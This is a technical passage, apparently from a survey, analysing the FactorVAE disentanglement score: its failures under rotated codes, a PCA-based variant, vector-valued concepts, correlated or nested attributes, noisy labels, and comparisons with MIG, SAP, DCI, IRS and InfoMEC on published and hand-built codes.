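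The score also fails abruptly. If the code were rotated by 44° instead of 45°, the normalised variances would be 0.48 and 0.52, always in the same order, so the score would be 1.

Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) explain in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* why some models are prone to such rotations. The usual prior, a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, is unchanged by rotation, and the decoder can learn to undo a rotation of the codes. Neither the prior nor the reconstruction error therefore favours a code whose axes match the attributes. In an ordinary VAE, the encoder adds noise to each dimension independently, which does favour particular axes. Some other models have an encoder that adds no noise, and training pushes only the overall distribution of codes towards the prior, so nothing in the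 objective ties the attributes to the axes.

### The PCA FactorVAE metric

Saha and colleagues proposed a version of the score that looks for directions instead of axes. It uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds a set of perpendicular directions in a cloud of points and ranks them by how much the points vary along each one. The procedure is:

1. Pick an attribute and one of its values. Sample L examples with this value, let the other attributes vary, and encode the examples.
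2. Apply PCA to the L codes and keep the direction with the lowest variance, as a vector u of length 1.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 N times for the same attribute, each time with a randomly chosen value. This gives the directions u₁, …, u_N.
4. Combine them into one direction u\* for the attribute, the unit vector that maximises the sum of (u\* · uᵢ)². This is the leading eigenvector of the average of the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ.
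5. Do the same for every attribute.
6. For each batch, compare its lowest-variance direction with the directions of all the attributes, and predict the attribute whose direction is most similar by cosine similarity. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Step 4 uses squares because PCA does not determine the sign of a direction. The vectors u and −u describe the same line, but they could cancel in a plain average. For the same reason, an implementation of step 6 should ignore the sign of the cosine.

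In the rotated example, fixing f₁ leaves variation only along (1, −1)/√2, so the lowest-variance direction is (1, 1)/√2 in every batch. When f₂ is fixed instead, the lowest-variance direction is (1, −1)/√2. The direction therefore identifies the fixed attribute every time, and the score is 1.

Saha and colleagues compared both versions of the score on seven models, each with six latent dimensions and ten random seeds. RAE, WAE and AVAE are models of the kind that need not align with the axes. The mean scores, in per cent, were:

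| Model | dSprites, axes | dSprites, directions | 3D Shapes, axes | 3D Shapes, directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 64.8 | 75.6 | 56.2 | 55.0 |
| β-TCVAE | 75.6 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 61.8 | 70.7 | 51.9 | 48.9 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 60.7 | 69.1 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| RAE | 64.2 | 82.0 | 53.6 | 70.9 |
| WAE | 47.9 | 62.7 | 48.5 | 52.3 |
| AVAE | 59.0 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 91.9 |

AVAE and RAE gained the most, by 17 to 20 points on both datasets, as we would expect if their codes were rotated. AVAE's gain on 3D Shapes is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. β-TCVAE's fall of 6.4 points on dSprites is much less certain, because its new score had a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds, which makes the fall only about 1.3 standard errors.

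Saha and colleagues write that every other model improved consistently, but in their table for 3D Shapes, the VAE lost 1.2 points and DIP-VAE-I lost 3.0. (The table gives the second difference as 2.00, which does not match the two means.) Both losses are small compared with the variation between seeds.

### What the new metric accepts

The new metric is also more lenient, so a higher score does not prove that rotation was the problem. Suppose a code has as many dimensions as attributes and is an invertible linear mixture of them. Fixing one attribute then leaves exactly one direction with no variance. That direction is the same in every batch and different for each attribute, so every such code scores 1, however unevenly it stretches or skews the attributes.

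The three mixed dimensions that wrongly got a perfect original score would therefore get a perfect score here too. The direction for the first attribute is proportional to the coefficients that recover that attribute from the code, (7.14, −2.86, −3.57), and the direction for the second is proportional to (−2.86, 7.14, −3.57). The lines along these directions meet at about 67°. A pure rotation of equally scaled attributes would give 90°, so the angles contain information that the score leaves out. In Saha and colleagues' plots for models trained on 3D Shapes, the directions for AVAE are almost perpendicular, which supports the reading that its code is mainly rotated, but those for WAE are not.

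The mutual information gap, a different metric that compares the two most informative dimensions for each attribute, gives a similar result. For AVAE on 3D Shapes, it rose from 0.08 to 0.67 when Saha and colleagues projected the code onto the estimated directions.

The published algorithm also has no normalisation step, so the lowest-variance direction could simply be one along which the code hardly ever varies. Suppose that three dimensions encode one attribute each, that their overall variances are 1, 1 and 0.01, and that each keeps 5% of its variance when its attribute is fixed:

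| Fixed attribute | Variance of dimension 1 | Variance of dimension 2 | Variance of dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Second | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.0005 |

Dimension 3 has the lowest variance in every row. All three attributes therefore get nearly the same direction, and the accuracy is close to chance. The original FactorVAE score would be 1, because it compares 0.05 with 1 in each case.

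Omitting this step lowers the score of a good code, at least in this example. The omission might also explain why β-TCVAE's score fell on dSprites. A strong penalty can make some dimensions almost constant, and with six dimensions for five varying attributes, the model could lose one and still have one for each attribute. Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the ordinary VAE's score rose on the same data.

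*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the dataset for the ordinary score. Doing the same here would solve the problem in this table but not in general. Two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.985 still have a variance of only 0.015 along the direction of their difference. A general solution would have to remove the directions that carry almost no information and then rescale every remaining direction to variance 1, a step known as *whitening*. But whitening turns any linear mixture of independent attributes into a pure rotation, so the angles would no longer show the skew.

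### Concepts stored as vectors

Some recent models give each concept a vector instead of a single number. *Visual Concepts Tokenization* (2022) introduced VCT, which represents an image as 20 such vectors. *DisDiff* (2023), which adds an encoder to a pre-trained diffusion model, uses vectors with 32 dimensions. A vector can represent an attribute whose values form a circle, such as orientation. Vectors may also be easier for later models to use. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, found that simple classifiers recognised new combinations of attributes more accurately from vector-based codes.

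The FactorVAE score, however, needs a single variance for each candidate. The usual solution goes back to *Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts* (2021), which introduced a model called COMET. Because standard metrics take one flat list of numbers, the paper extracted principal components from the set of vectors and used those as the code. It did this for three other metrics and did not report the FactorVAE score. The VCT and DisDiff papers later applied the same step to the FactorVAE score, and *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "common practice" for high-dimensional codes.

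One can apply PCA either to each concept's vector separately or to all the vectors together, and the two versions have different faults. *Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts* appears to describe the second version, while the papers on VCT and DisDiff describe the step in a sentence that fits both.

Keeping only the first component of each vector can hide mixing. Suppose a concept's vector varies with size along one direction, with a variance of 10, and with colour along a perpendicular direction, with a variance of 9. The first component depends only on size, so it looks like a perfect match for size, although colour accounts for 47% of the vector's variance. Keeping one component also loses information about a cyclic attribute. If the vector traces out a circle as the attribute changes, the first component keeps only one of the circle's two coordinates.

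Applying PCA to all the vectors together can mix concepts that the model had kept apart, because PCA ranks directions by variance without using the boundaries between vectors. If two separate concepts each have a variance of 1, every direction in the plane they span has the same variance, so variance can't identify the original two. The directions PCA returns then depend on sampling error, and may be the 45° rotation that reduces the score to chance. PCA may also lose a concept with little variance if too few components are kept.

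*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) shows that PCA can change the score considerably even when the code already consists of single numbers. It applied PCA to models trained on versions of 3D Shapes in which two attributes were correlated. For three such versions, the score of a β-VAE fell from 0.83–0.84 to 0.69–0.72. The FactorVAE model started lower, at 0.60–0.64, and its score rose slightly in two cases and fell slightly in the third. PCA therefore lowered the score most for the codes that were better aligned with their axes.

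Yang and colleagues trained four models in both forms, with one number per concept and with a vector per concept. The table compares the FactorVAE score on 3D Shapes with the disentanglement component of DCI, which measures how exclusively each dimension helps to predict a single attribute:

| Model | Score, numbers | Score, vectors | DCI, numbers | DCI, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
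| β-TCVAE | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Structural autoencoder | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| VCT | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

For β-TCVAE, DCI fell by half but the FactorVAE score hardly changed, so it did not reflect the loss of disentanglement. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to an approximation they had to make in the vector version's training objective. Both metrics used the reduced code, so neither measures what the reduction discarded.

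EncDiff belongs only partly in this group, because its encoder first produces 20 single numbers and a separate small network then turns each into a vector. The main results are for the single numbers, so they did not require PCA. A variant that produces the vectors directly, without this bottleneck, also scored 0.999 on 3D Shapes, but its DCI was 0.900 instead of 0.969. DCI is the paper's preferred metric for comparing versions of EncDiff, because their FactorVAE scores are all close to 1. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained EncDiff on 3D Shapes in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* and also obtained a FactorVAE score close to 1 (0.9999), with a DCI of 0.901.

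On Cars3D, the original EncDiff paper reports a score of 0.773 for the method, Zheng and colleagues report 0.779, and Chi and colleagues report 0.948. The gap could arise if Chi and colleagues scored PCA-reduced vectors and the others scored the 20 numbers, but differences in training could also explain it. A score for this kind of code is hard to interpret without knowing which representation was scored.

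A high score after PCA is still informative about the original code. Cao and colleagues point out that if the reduced code looks disentangled, the original must contain at least a linear transformation of the attributes. However, the original dimensions or vectors may not correspond to single attributes.

Using an index instead of PCA also gives one value per concept. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) describes a model that links each type of attribute to one of a fixed set of learned vectors. To compute DCI, the paper replaces each vector with its index in the set. An index is a category, so using it for the FactorVAE score would require the categorical variance that Kim and Mnih defined for discrete dimensions.

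For continuous vectors, a simpler option is to sum the variances of all the coordinates in a concept's vector and divide the batch's sum by the whole dataset's. Rotating the vector does not change this ratio, and no component is lost. In the size and colour example, fixing size would give 9/19, or 0.47, whereas the first principal component gives 0.

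## Attributes that are correlated or cannot be held fixed

The FactorVAE score needs attributes that are independent and can be fixed one at a time, as Kim and Mnih concede. dSprites and 3D Shapes meet both conditions by design, but few collections of photographs do.

### Setting and selecting

If a program draws the images, one can *set* an attribute, for example by drawing every object large and choosing everything else as before. With a collection of existing images, one can only *select* the examples that show large objects. If large objects are more often red, selecting on size also changes the distribution of colours, whereas setting the size does not.

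Selecting objects that have a given attribute value is different from setting the attribute to that value. Suter and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that learns from 3D-printed objects, where the printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours. Selecting objects of one colour also changes the mix of shapes, so a change in the code may be due to the shape. Locatello and colleagues class the FactorVAE score among the metrics that require interventions, which means setting attributes. On dSprites, selecting and setting give the same result, so papers that use this dataset rarely need to distinguish them.

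Attributes can be separate concepts and still be correlated. In an example from Carbonneau and colleagues, knowing the type of a fruit helps to predict its colour.

### One dimension with two possible names

Let f₁ and f₂ be normally distributed attributes with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, such as a person's height and foot length, and let f₃ be independent of both. The code has two dimensions, z₁ = f₂ and z₂ = f₃, so it does not store f₁.

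Among examples with the same f₁, the variance of f₂ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The normalised variance of z₁ is therefore 0.36 when we select on f₁, while that of z₂ stays at 1. With batches of 64, z₁ wins practically every vote for f₁. If we set f₁ instead, both dimensions keep their full variance and each wins about half of the votes. With 300 votes per attribute, the expected counts are:

| Method | Winning dimension | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
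|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | z₁ | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Selecting | z₂ | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Setting | z₁ | 150 | 300 | 0 |
| Setting | z₂ | 150 | 0 | 300 |

When we set the attributes, the majority rule correctly labels z₁ as f₂. When we select examples instead, z₁ has equal expected counts for f₁ and f₂, so its label depends on which attribute happened to come up more often. The score is 600/900, or 0.67, in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the score.

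The average variance decline does better here. In the row for z₁, it is 0.64 for f₁ and 1 for f₂, so comparing the two correctly matches z₁ to f₂. But correlation can also make a mixed dimension look as if it encodes a single attribute. If z = f₁ + f₂ and the attributes are independent, fixing either one leaves half of the variance. At a correlation of 0.8, selecting samples with the same value of either one leaves only a tenth (0.36 of 3.6). Each attribute then appears to explain 90% of the variance, and the two shares add up to 180%.

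### Models trained on correlated data

Correlation in the training data can also change the code itself. To study this, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models for *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, 2,880 of them without any supervision. They used six types of VAE, each with six settings and five random seeds, on versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D (images of a robotic arm) in which one pair of attributes was correlated.

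They sampled the pair so that its values lay near a diagonal line, with a spread σ of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the attributes' range. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For attributes with many evenly spaced values, these three settings give correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

A VAE's prior treats the latent dimensions as independent, so a model with one dimension per attribute would also generate combinations that are rare in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove, under some smoothness assumptions, that a model with such a prior can match correlated data perfectly only if its dimensions mix the attributes.

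The trained models behaved as predicted when the correlation was strong. On 3D Shapes with correlated size and viewing angle, one dimension typically followed the diagonal, along which both attributes increase together, and another followed the direction across it. To measure this, Träuble and colleagues linked each attribute to the dimensions that helped to predict it, removed the weaker links step by step, and recorded how strong the links had to be before the two attributes no longer shared a dimension. A higher value means that the pair is harder to separate:

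| Pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3D Shapes, median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites, median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
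| MPI3D, median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes and much smaller on the other two datasets. The FactorVAE score and the other standard metrics showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, whether Träuble and colleagues computed them on correlated or uncorrelated data. They attribute this partly to averaging over all attributes, most of which were unaffected. When they used only the two correlated attributes, DCI tracked the mixing, while the other metrics showed little or no trend.

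A small calculation shows how the FactorVAE score can miss the mixing. Suppose that a code has a clean dimension for each of four attributes, and that two further attributes, f₁ and f₂, are rotated by 30°:

z₁ = 0.87f₁ + 0.50f₂
z₂ = 0.50f₁ − 0.87f₂

The normalised variances depend on the data used for the evaluation:

| Evaluation data | f₁ fixed: z₁ | f₁ fixed: z₂ | f₂ fixed: z₁ | f₂ fixed: z₂ | Score |
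|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.83 |

On uncorrelated data, the two attributes are matched to different dimensions and the score is perfect. On correlated data, both are matched to z₁, which lowers the score by one attribute out of six. The code is the same in both rows. Even the larger loss could easily go unnoticed among models that also differ in how well they separate the other attributes.

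Träuble and colleagues point out that the score would also be perfect if the code copied the correlated attributes, one per dimension. This is the correct result for matching, because each dimension then encodes its own attribute.

### Later studies

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports the FactorVAE score for a model trained on 3D Shapes with up to three correlated pairs of attributes. The mean over three seeds was 0.975 without correlation, 0.930 with one correlated pair, 0.997 with two and 0.965 with three. The paper concludes that the method is robust to correlation. The correlated versions have σ = 0.1, which would be a correlation above 0.9 on Träuble and colleagues' scale, so the test may well have been demanding. But the standard deviations were as high as 0.06, and a stable score does not rule out that the model mixed the correlated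 attributes. DCI fell slightly, from 0.84 to about 0.80.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, built artificial codes for four attributes and varied how strongly the attributes depended on each other. At the strongest dependence, the FactorVAE score was below its maximum even for a code with one clean dimension per attribute.

However, this extreme case is a weak argument against the score. Each attribute is a weighted average of the same four random numbers, and at the strongest dependence the weights are all equal, which makes the four attributes identical. Fixing one therefore fixes them all, so every dimension is constant and the vote is a tie. No method could tell from such data which dimension encodes which attribute. If the correlation is imperfect and the batches are large enough to show the imperfection, the clean dimension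 still has the lowest variance and gets the vote.

### Attributes that determine each other

Some attributes are nested, as when a car's model determines its brand. Suppose one dimension encodes the model and another the brand. Fixing the brand keeps only the brand dimension constant, but fixing the model keeps both constant. If small encoding errors break these ties evenly, the brand dimension gets half of the votes cast when the model is fixed. The majority rule still matches both dimensions to the right attributes, but the score is 0.75 even though the code is faultless.

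*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complicated case, an electrical circuit with four measurable attributes: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code that stores just temperature and current loses no information, but its FactorVAE score cannot exceed 0.5 because it has only two dimensions for four attributes.

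The votes also cannot show whether the first dimension encodes temperature or resistance, since fixing either one fixes the other. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be read from the code. For matching, giving such a dimension both names would be more accurate than keeping only the one with the most votes.

### Missing combinations and rare values

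If all the large objects in a dataset are cubes, the size dimension can still be tested on small and medium objects, provided that these come in every shape, but the result may not hold for large ones. A renderer can produce the missing combinations, although the encoder was not trained on anything like them. Träuble and colleagues tried this with a model trained on images in which size and viewing angle were strongly correlated. The model reconstructed the unfamiliar combinations, and their codes extended the pattern of the familiar ones. This is encouraging for tests on newly rendered images, though the detailed evidence comes from only a few models.

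Rare values cause a less obvious problem. Suppose only ten examples have a particular value, and the software fills each batch of 64 by drawing from them repeatedly. A variance estimated from ten normally distributed values has a relative standard error of 0.47, so an unrelated dimension may well have the lowest variance by chance. That dimension will tend to have the lowest variance in every batch, because every batch reuses the same ten examples. The votes can therefore be consistent but wrong, and collecting more of them does not help.

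### Noisy labels and unlisted attributes

Human annotators usually supply the attribute values for photographs. Kim and Mnih warn that such labels may be inconsistent or omit attributes that people find hard to identify. They trained models on CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, but treated its attributes as unknown and relied on latent traversals. CelebA does have yes-or-no labels, but some, such as "attractive", are matters of opinion.

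Random labelling errors make a good match look weaker. Suppose a dimension records a yes-or-no attribute perfectly, and both values are equally common. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 10% of the examples in a batch labelled "yes" are really "no". The dimension's variance in the batch is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, against 0.25 overall, so its normalised variance is 0.36. We got the same value for z₁ when we selected on f₁. A 64% drop in variance can therefore come from labelling errors alone, or from a dimension that encodes a different, correlated attribute when the labels are all correct.

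When an attribute is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors is enough to hide a match. If 2% of faces have a certain feature and 2% of all labels are wrong, half of the faces labelled as having the feature do not have it. In batches of faces with that label, a dimension that records the feature perfectly has a normalised variance of about 13, so it will practically never be the dimension with the lowest variance.

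Labeling errors that depend on another attribute are worse, because they can create false matches. If annotators label smiling people "attractive" more often, a dimension for smiling will vary less among faces with that label. Having several annotators label the same sample would show how often they disagree, but not a bias they share.

Correlation also makes unlisted attributes a bigger problem. When attributes are independent, a dimension for an unlisted attribute can win votes only by chance, and its variance decline is near 0. But if we remove f₂ from the list in the earlier example, z₁ still wins every vote for f₁, with a decline of 0.64, and neither the vote table nor the variance declines show that z₁ encodes something other than f₁.

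### Reweighting and matching examples

If one can only select, it is sometimes possible to imitate setting by giving the examples different weights. Suter and colleagues use a standard formula from causal inference:

p(x | f set to v) = Σ p(x | f = v, others) × p(others)

The sum runs over all combinations of the other attributes, each weighted by its frequency in the whole dataset rather than its frequency among the examples with f = v.

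For example, suppose half of all objects are large and half are red, with 90% of large objects red but only 10% of small ones, which is again a correlation of 0.8. A dimension that encodes only colour has a normalised variance of 0.36 among large objects. Weighting each large red object by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each large object of another colour by 0.5/0.1 = 5 restores the even split between red and other colours. This returns the normalised variance to 1 and removes the false match.

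Reweighting makes the variance estimates less precise. A typical batch of 64 large objects contains only about six that are not red, and these carry half of the weight. The weighted batch is about as informative as 23 equally weighted examples. *Matching*, which keeps equal numbers of red and other objects and discards the rest, would leave about 12. One should also reweight the data used for the overall variance, since a mixed dimension can have a different variance once the attributes are independent.

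The formula works only if every combination occurs, because weighting cannot create missing examples. It also assumes that the listed attributes do not affect each other, although they may have a common cause. It balances only labeled attributes, so it cannot remove the false match for an unlisted f₂.

### Fixing pairs of attributes

One can also select on a second attribute and check whether the variance falls further. In the first example, selecting on f₁ lowers the variance of z₁ to 0.36, and adding f₂ lowers it to 0. Selecting on f₂ first lowers it to 0 immediately, so adding f₁ has no further effect. The dimension therefore depends on f₂ and is related to f₁ only because the two attributes are correlated.

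Almudévar and Ortega use the same idea to adapt modularity to dependent attributes. They require that, once the matched attribute is known, the dimension gives no further information about the other attributes. A dimension for the shape of a fruit can satisfy this condition even though bananas are usually yellow.

Fixing more attributes leaves fewer examples in each group. With 20,000 examples and ten evenly filled bins per attribute, fixing one attribute leaves 2,000 examples, fixing two leaves 200 and fixing three leaves 20. If the attributes are correlated, some groups are much smaller. Carbonneau and colleagues tested a metric called Z-max variance, which fixes every attribute except one, on 20,000 examples with eight attributes in ten bins each. With too few examples per combination, a perfect code scored below 1 and random noise scored above 0. Coarser bins would put more examples in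 each combination but reduce precision.

### The interventional robustness score

Suter and colleagues' *interventional robustness score* (IRS) summarises how far other attributes move a dimension's average. For a dimension z and an attribute f, it works as follows:

1. Set f to a value v and compute the mean of z.
2. Also set the other attributes to particular values and compute how far the mean of z moves. Repeat this for every combination of their values and keep the largest movement.
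3. Average these largest movements over the values of f, weighted by how common each value is.
4. Divide the result by the largest movement of z away from its overall mean when no attribute is fixed, and subtract this ratio from 1.

A value of 1 means only f affects the dimension. The attribute with the highest value is the match. In the example with size and colour, a dimension that encodes only colour gets 1 for colour and 0 for size, provided the means are computed from data generated by setting the attributes or from correctly reweighted data.

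The IRS uses the largest movement instead of an average, so it can detect rare but strong influences. Suter and colleagues describe a dimension that followed scale almost linearly on average. Among the 50 dimensions of five models, it ranked in the top third by mutual information. It ranked in the bottom 4% by robustness because changes in position or orientation could still move it considerably.

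*Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) includes the IRS among the four metrics in its main ranking of models, on the grounds that confounding makes other metrics overlook causal effects. However, Suter and colleagues note that the data the IRS needs to cover all combinations of attributes generally grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If each combination has only a few noisy examples, the largest movement may also be due to chance. Carbonneau and colleagues found that even a perfect code scores below 1 on the IRS if the attributes are continuous, because examples in the same bin still differ slightly.

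### Information measures that allow for dependence

Mutual information between a dimension and an attribute has the same problem as variance: a dimension for colour also carries information about size if the two are correlated. Some measures correct for this. Latte, a software library of metrics for latent dimensions, includes the *dependency-aware latent information gap* (DLIG):

DLIG = [I(a, z) − I(b, z)] / H(a | b)

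Here a is the attribute that the dimension z carries the most information about, and b is the attribute it carries the second most about. I is mutual information, and H(a | b) is the uncertainty about a that remains once b is known.

In the example with size and colour, a dimension that equals colour carries 1 bit about colour and 0.53 bits about size. The plain difference is only 0.47 bits, even though the dimension matches colour exactly. The DLIG divides this difference by the uncertainty about colour that remains once size is known, which is also 0.47 bits, so the DLIG is 1. As the correlation approaches 1, both the difference and the divisor approach 0, and small estimation errors can change the result a lot. For nested attributes, the divisor can be exactly 0.

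Latte's documentation also says that, if the user specifies no assignment, the software pairs the first dimension with the first attribute, the second with the second, and so on. This default suits models trained to use particular dimensions for particular attributes, but for other models the user has to find the matches first.

Almudévar and Ortega propose two quantities. *Minimality* is the mutual information between a dimension and an attribute divided by the total information in the dimension, and *sufficiency* is the same mutual information divided by the total information in the attribute. The colour dimension has a minimality of 1 for colour and 0.53 for size, so picking the attribute with the higher value gives the right match. If the code has no other dimension related to size, the sufficiency for size is also only 0.53, so the code does not fully store size.

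### Testing a match under a different correlation

A match that rests only on correlation should fail when the correlation changes. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) applies this test to whole models. It trains them on correlated data and measures how well they predict an attribute on three test sets, where the correlation is the same as in training, absent or reversed.

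The same test can check a single dimension. In the first example, the best linear prediction of f₁ from z₁ is 0.8z₁. Its mean squared error is 0.36 under the original correlation, 1.64 without correlation and 2.92 with the correlation reversed. Always guessing the mean gives an error of 1. A dimension that stored f₁ itself would predict it equally well on all three test sets. Without a renderer, building the second and third sets requires enough examples that break the original correlation, such as tall people with small feet, and a strongly correlated dataset lacks them.

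## How the score compares with other measures on the same representations

A perfect FactorVAE score can come from a clean code, a code that splits attributes over several dimensions, or a code whose dimensions mix attributes. Other disentanglement measures score these codes differently, so computing several of them on the same code can help identify which case applies.

### Five other measures

| Measure | Question |
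|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | Which dimension varies least when one attribute is fixed? |
| Vary-one score | Which dimension varies most when only one attribute changes? |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | How much more information about an attribute does the best dimension carry than the second-best? |
| SAP | How much better does the best dimension predict an attribute than the second-best? |
| DCI | Is each dimension useful for predicting only one attribute, and does each attribute need only one dimension? |
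| InfoMEC | The same questions as for DCI, answered with mutual information |

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the *vary-one score* in *Relevance Factor VAE*. They reverse Kim and Mnih's procedure by fixing every attribute except one, taking the dimension with the highest variance, and guessing the varying attribute by majority vote.

MIG is the average over all attributes f of

[I(f; best dimension) − I(f; second-best dimension)] / H(f)

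where I is mutual information and H(f) is the entropy of the attribute. It is 1 if, for every attribute, one dimension determines it and no other dimension carries any information about it.

*SAP* (attribute predictability score) also uses the gap between the two best dimensions, but it scores each dimension by how well it alone predicts the attribute. The score is the R² of a linear regression for continuous attributes and the balanced accuracy of a decision tree for categories. In a linear code with independent attributes, R² equals the average variance decline, so SAP is the average gap in that decline between the two best dimensions. SAP would be only 0.14 for the three mixed dimensions that get a perfect FactorVAE score.

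DCI requires a model, usually a lasso regression or a random forest, that predicts each attribute from the whole code. The model's coefficients or splits show how important each dimension was for each attribute. Let p_k be the share of a dimension's importance that belongs to attribute k. Its disentanglement is then

D = 1 + Σ p_k log_K p_k

which is 1 if the dimension serves one attribute and 0 if it serves all K equally. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important dimensions. Completeness applies the same formula to the dimensions that serve one attribute, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

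InfoMEC, which Kyle Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2023, scores modularity, explicitness and compactness separately. A dimension's modularity is its highest normalised mutual information with any attribute, divided by the sum of its normalised mutual information with all attributes, then rescaled so that an even split gives 0. If a dimension carries equal information about two of five attributes and none about the other three, it gets 0.38 on this scale and 0.57 for DCI disentanglement.

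### Ten codes with known answers

Trained models are a poor test of a measure because nobody knows in advance what their dimensions encode, so Zhang and Sugiyama defined ten codes by hand. Three attributes, f₁, f₂ and f₃, each take 11 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, in every combination. The table shows eight of the codes. Its last column lists the calculated scores that Kim and Mnih's majority vote would give these codes with large batches.

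| Code | Contents | FactorVAE score, as published | MIG | DCI disentanglement | FactorVAE score, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Rotation and exponential, applied twice | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.28 | At least 0.83 |
| Rotation | Random rotation of the attributes | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | At least 0.67 |
| Duplicate | f₁, f₂, f₃, f₁, f₂, f₃, f₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complement | f₂, f₃, f₁, f₃, f₁, f₂ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
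| Misalignment | f₂, f₃, f₁ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redundancy | f₁, −f₁, f₂, f₃ | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Random | Unrelated to the attributes | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The zeros are surprising because the majority vote learns which attribute goes with which dimension, so reordering the dimensions, as the misalignment code does, should not affect the score. The published values fit a simpler rule that counts a vote as correct only if the winning dimension has the same index as the fixed attribute. In the misalignment code, fixing f₁ makes dimension 3 constant, fixing f₂ makes dimension 1 constant, and fixing f₃ makes dimension 2 constant, so the indices never match. In the redundancy code, only f₁ is in the dimension with its own index, so one vote in three is correct. If ties go to the lowest index, the rule also reproduces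 the values for the duplicate, complement and constant codes.

Zhang and Sugiyama's results for trained models support the same conclusion, because a majority vote could hardly score so far below chance. Their four types of VAE scored between 0.20 and 0.22 on Cars3D, where chance is 0.33, and between 0.07 and 0.11 on MPI3D, where chance is 0.14.

Comparing indices makes sense under the paper's definition of modularity, which assigns each part of the code to a particular attribute in advance. The duplicate, complement and misalignment codes are not modular by that definition. But other papers compute the FactorVAE score on a flat list of numbers whose order doesn't matter, and each number in these three codes copies a single attribute. The two scores of zero are therefore not evidence against the usual FactorVAE score.

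The rotation code would also score higher with a majority vote. Because the attributes have equal variance, each attribute's shares of the three dimensions add up to 1, and so do the three shares within each dimension. The winning share for each attribute is at least 1/3, so one dimension can win for all three attributes only if each of its shares is exactly 1/3. Otherwise at least two dimensions win, and the score is at least 0.67.

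The MIG column also seems to depart from the standard definition. The duplicate code contains f₁ twice, so the top two dimensions tie and the gap should be 0 instead of 1. The published values fit a gap between the top two attributes for each dimension, a variant that Carbonneau and colleagues list separately as MIG-sup.

With these corrections, the score and DCI agree on the four codes that copy attributes. They still disagree on one of the two codes whose dimensions mix attributes, the entanglement code, where the score is at least 0.83 and DCI is 0.28. They probably also disagree on the other, the rotation code.

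### Changing one property at a time

Carbonneau and colleagues used larger artificial codes, mostly with eight attributes and 20,000 examples, and changed one property at a time.

When clean dimensions were blended with increasing amounts of noise, the FactorVAE score was fairly robust, while MIG fell because noise pushes values into neighbouring bins. With a weight of 0.6 on the attribute and 0.4 on the noise, fixing the attribute still lowers the variance of its dimension by 69%, so that dimension wins almost every vote. This robustness helps in finding where a code stores an attribute, but it also means that the score can be 1 even when the attribute's value can be read from its dimension only roughly. DCI with a lasso regression gave pure noise more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness, because the few coefficients that survive by chance make dimensions look specialised.

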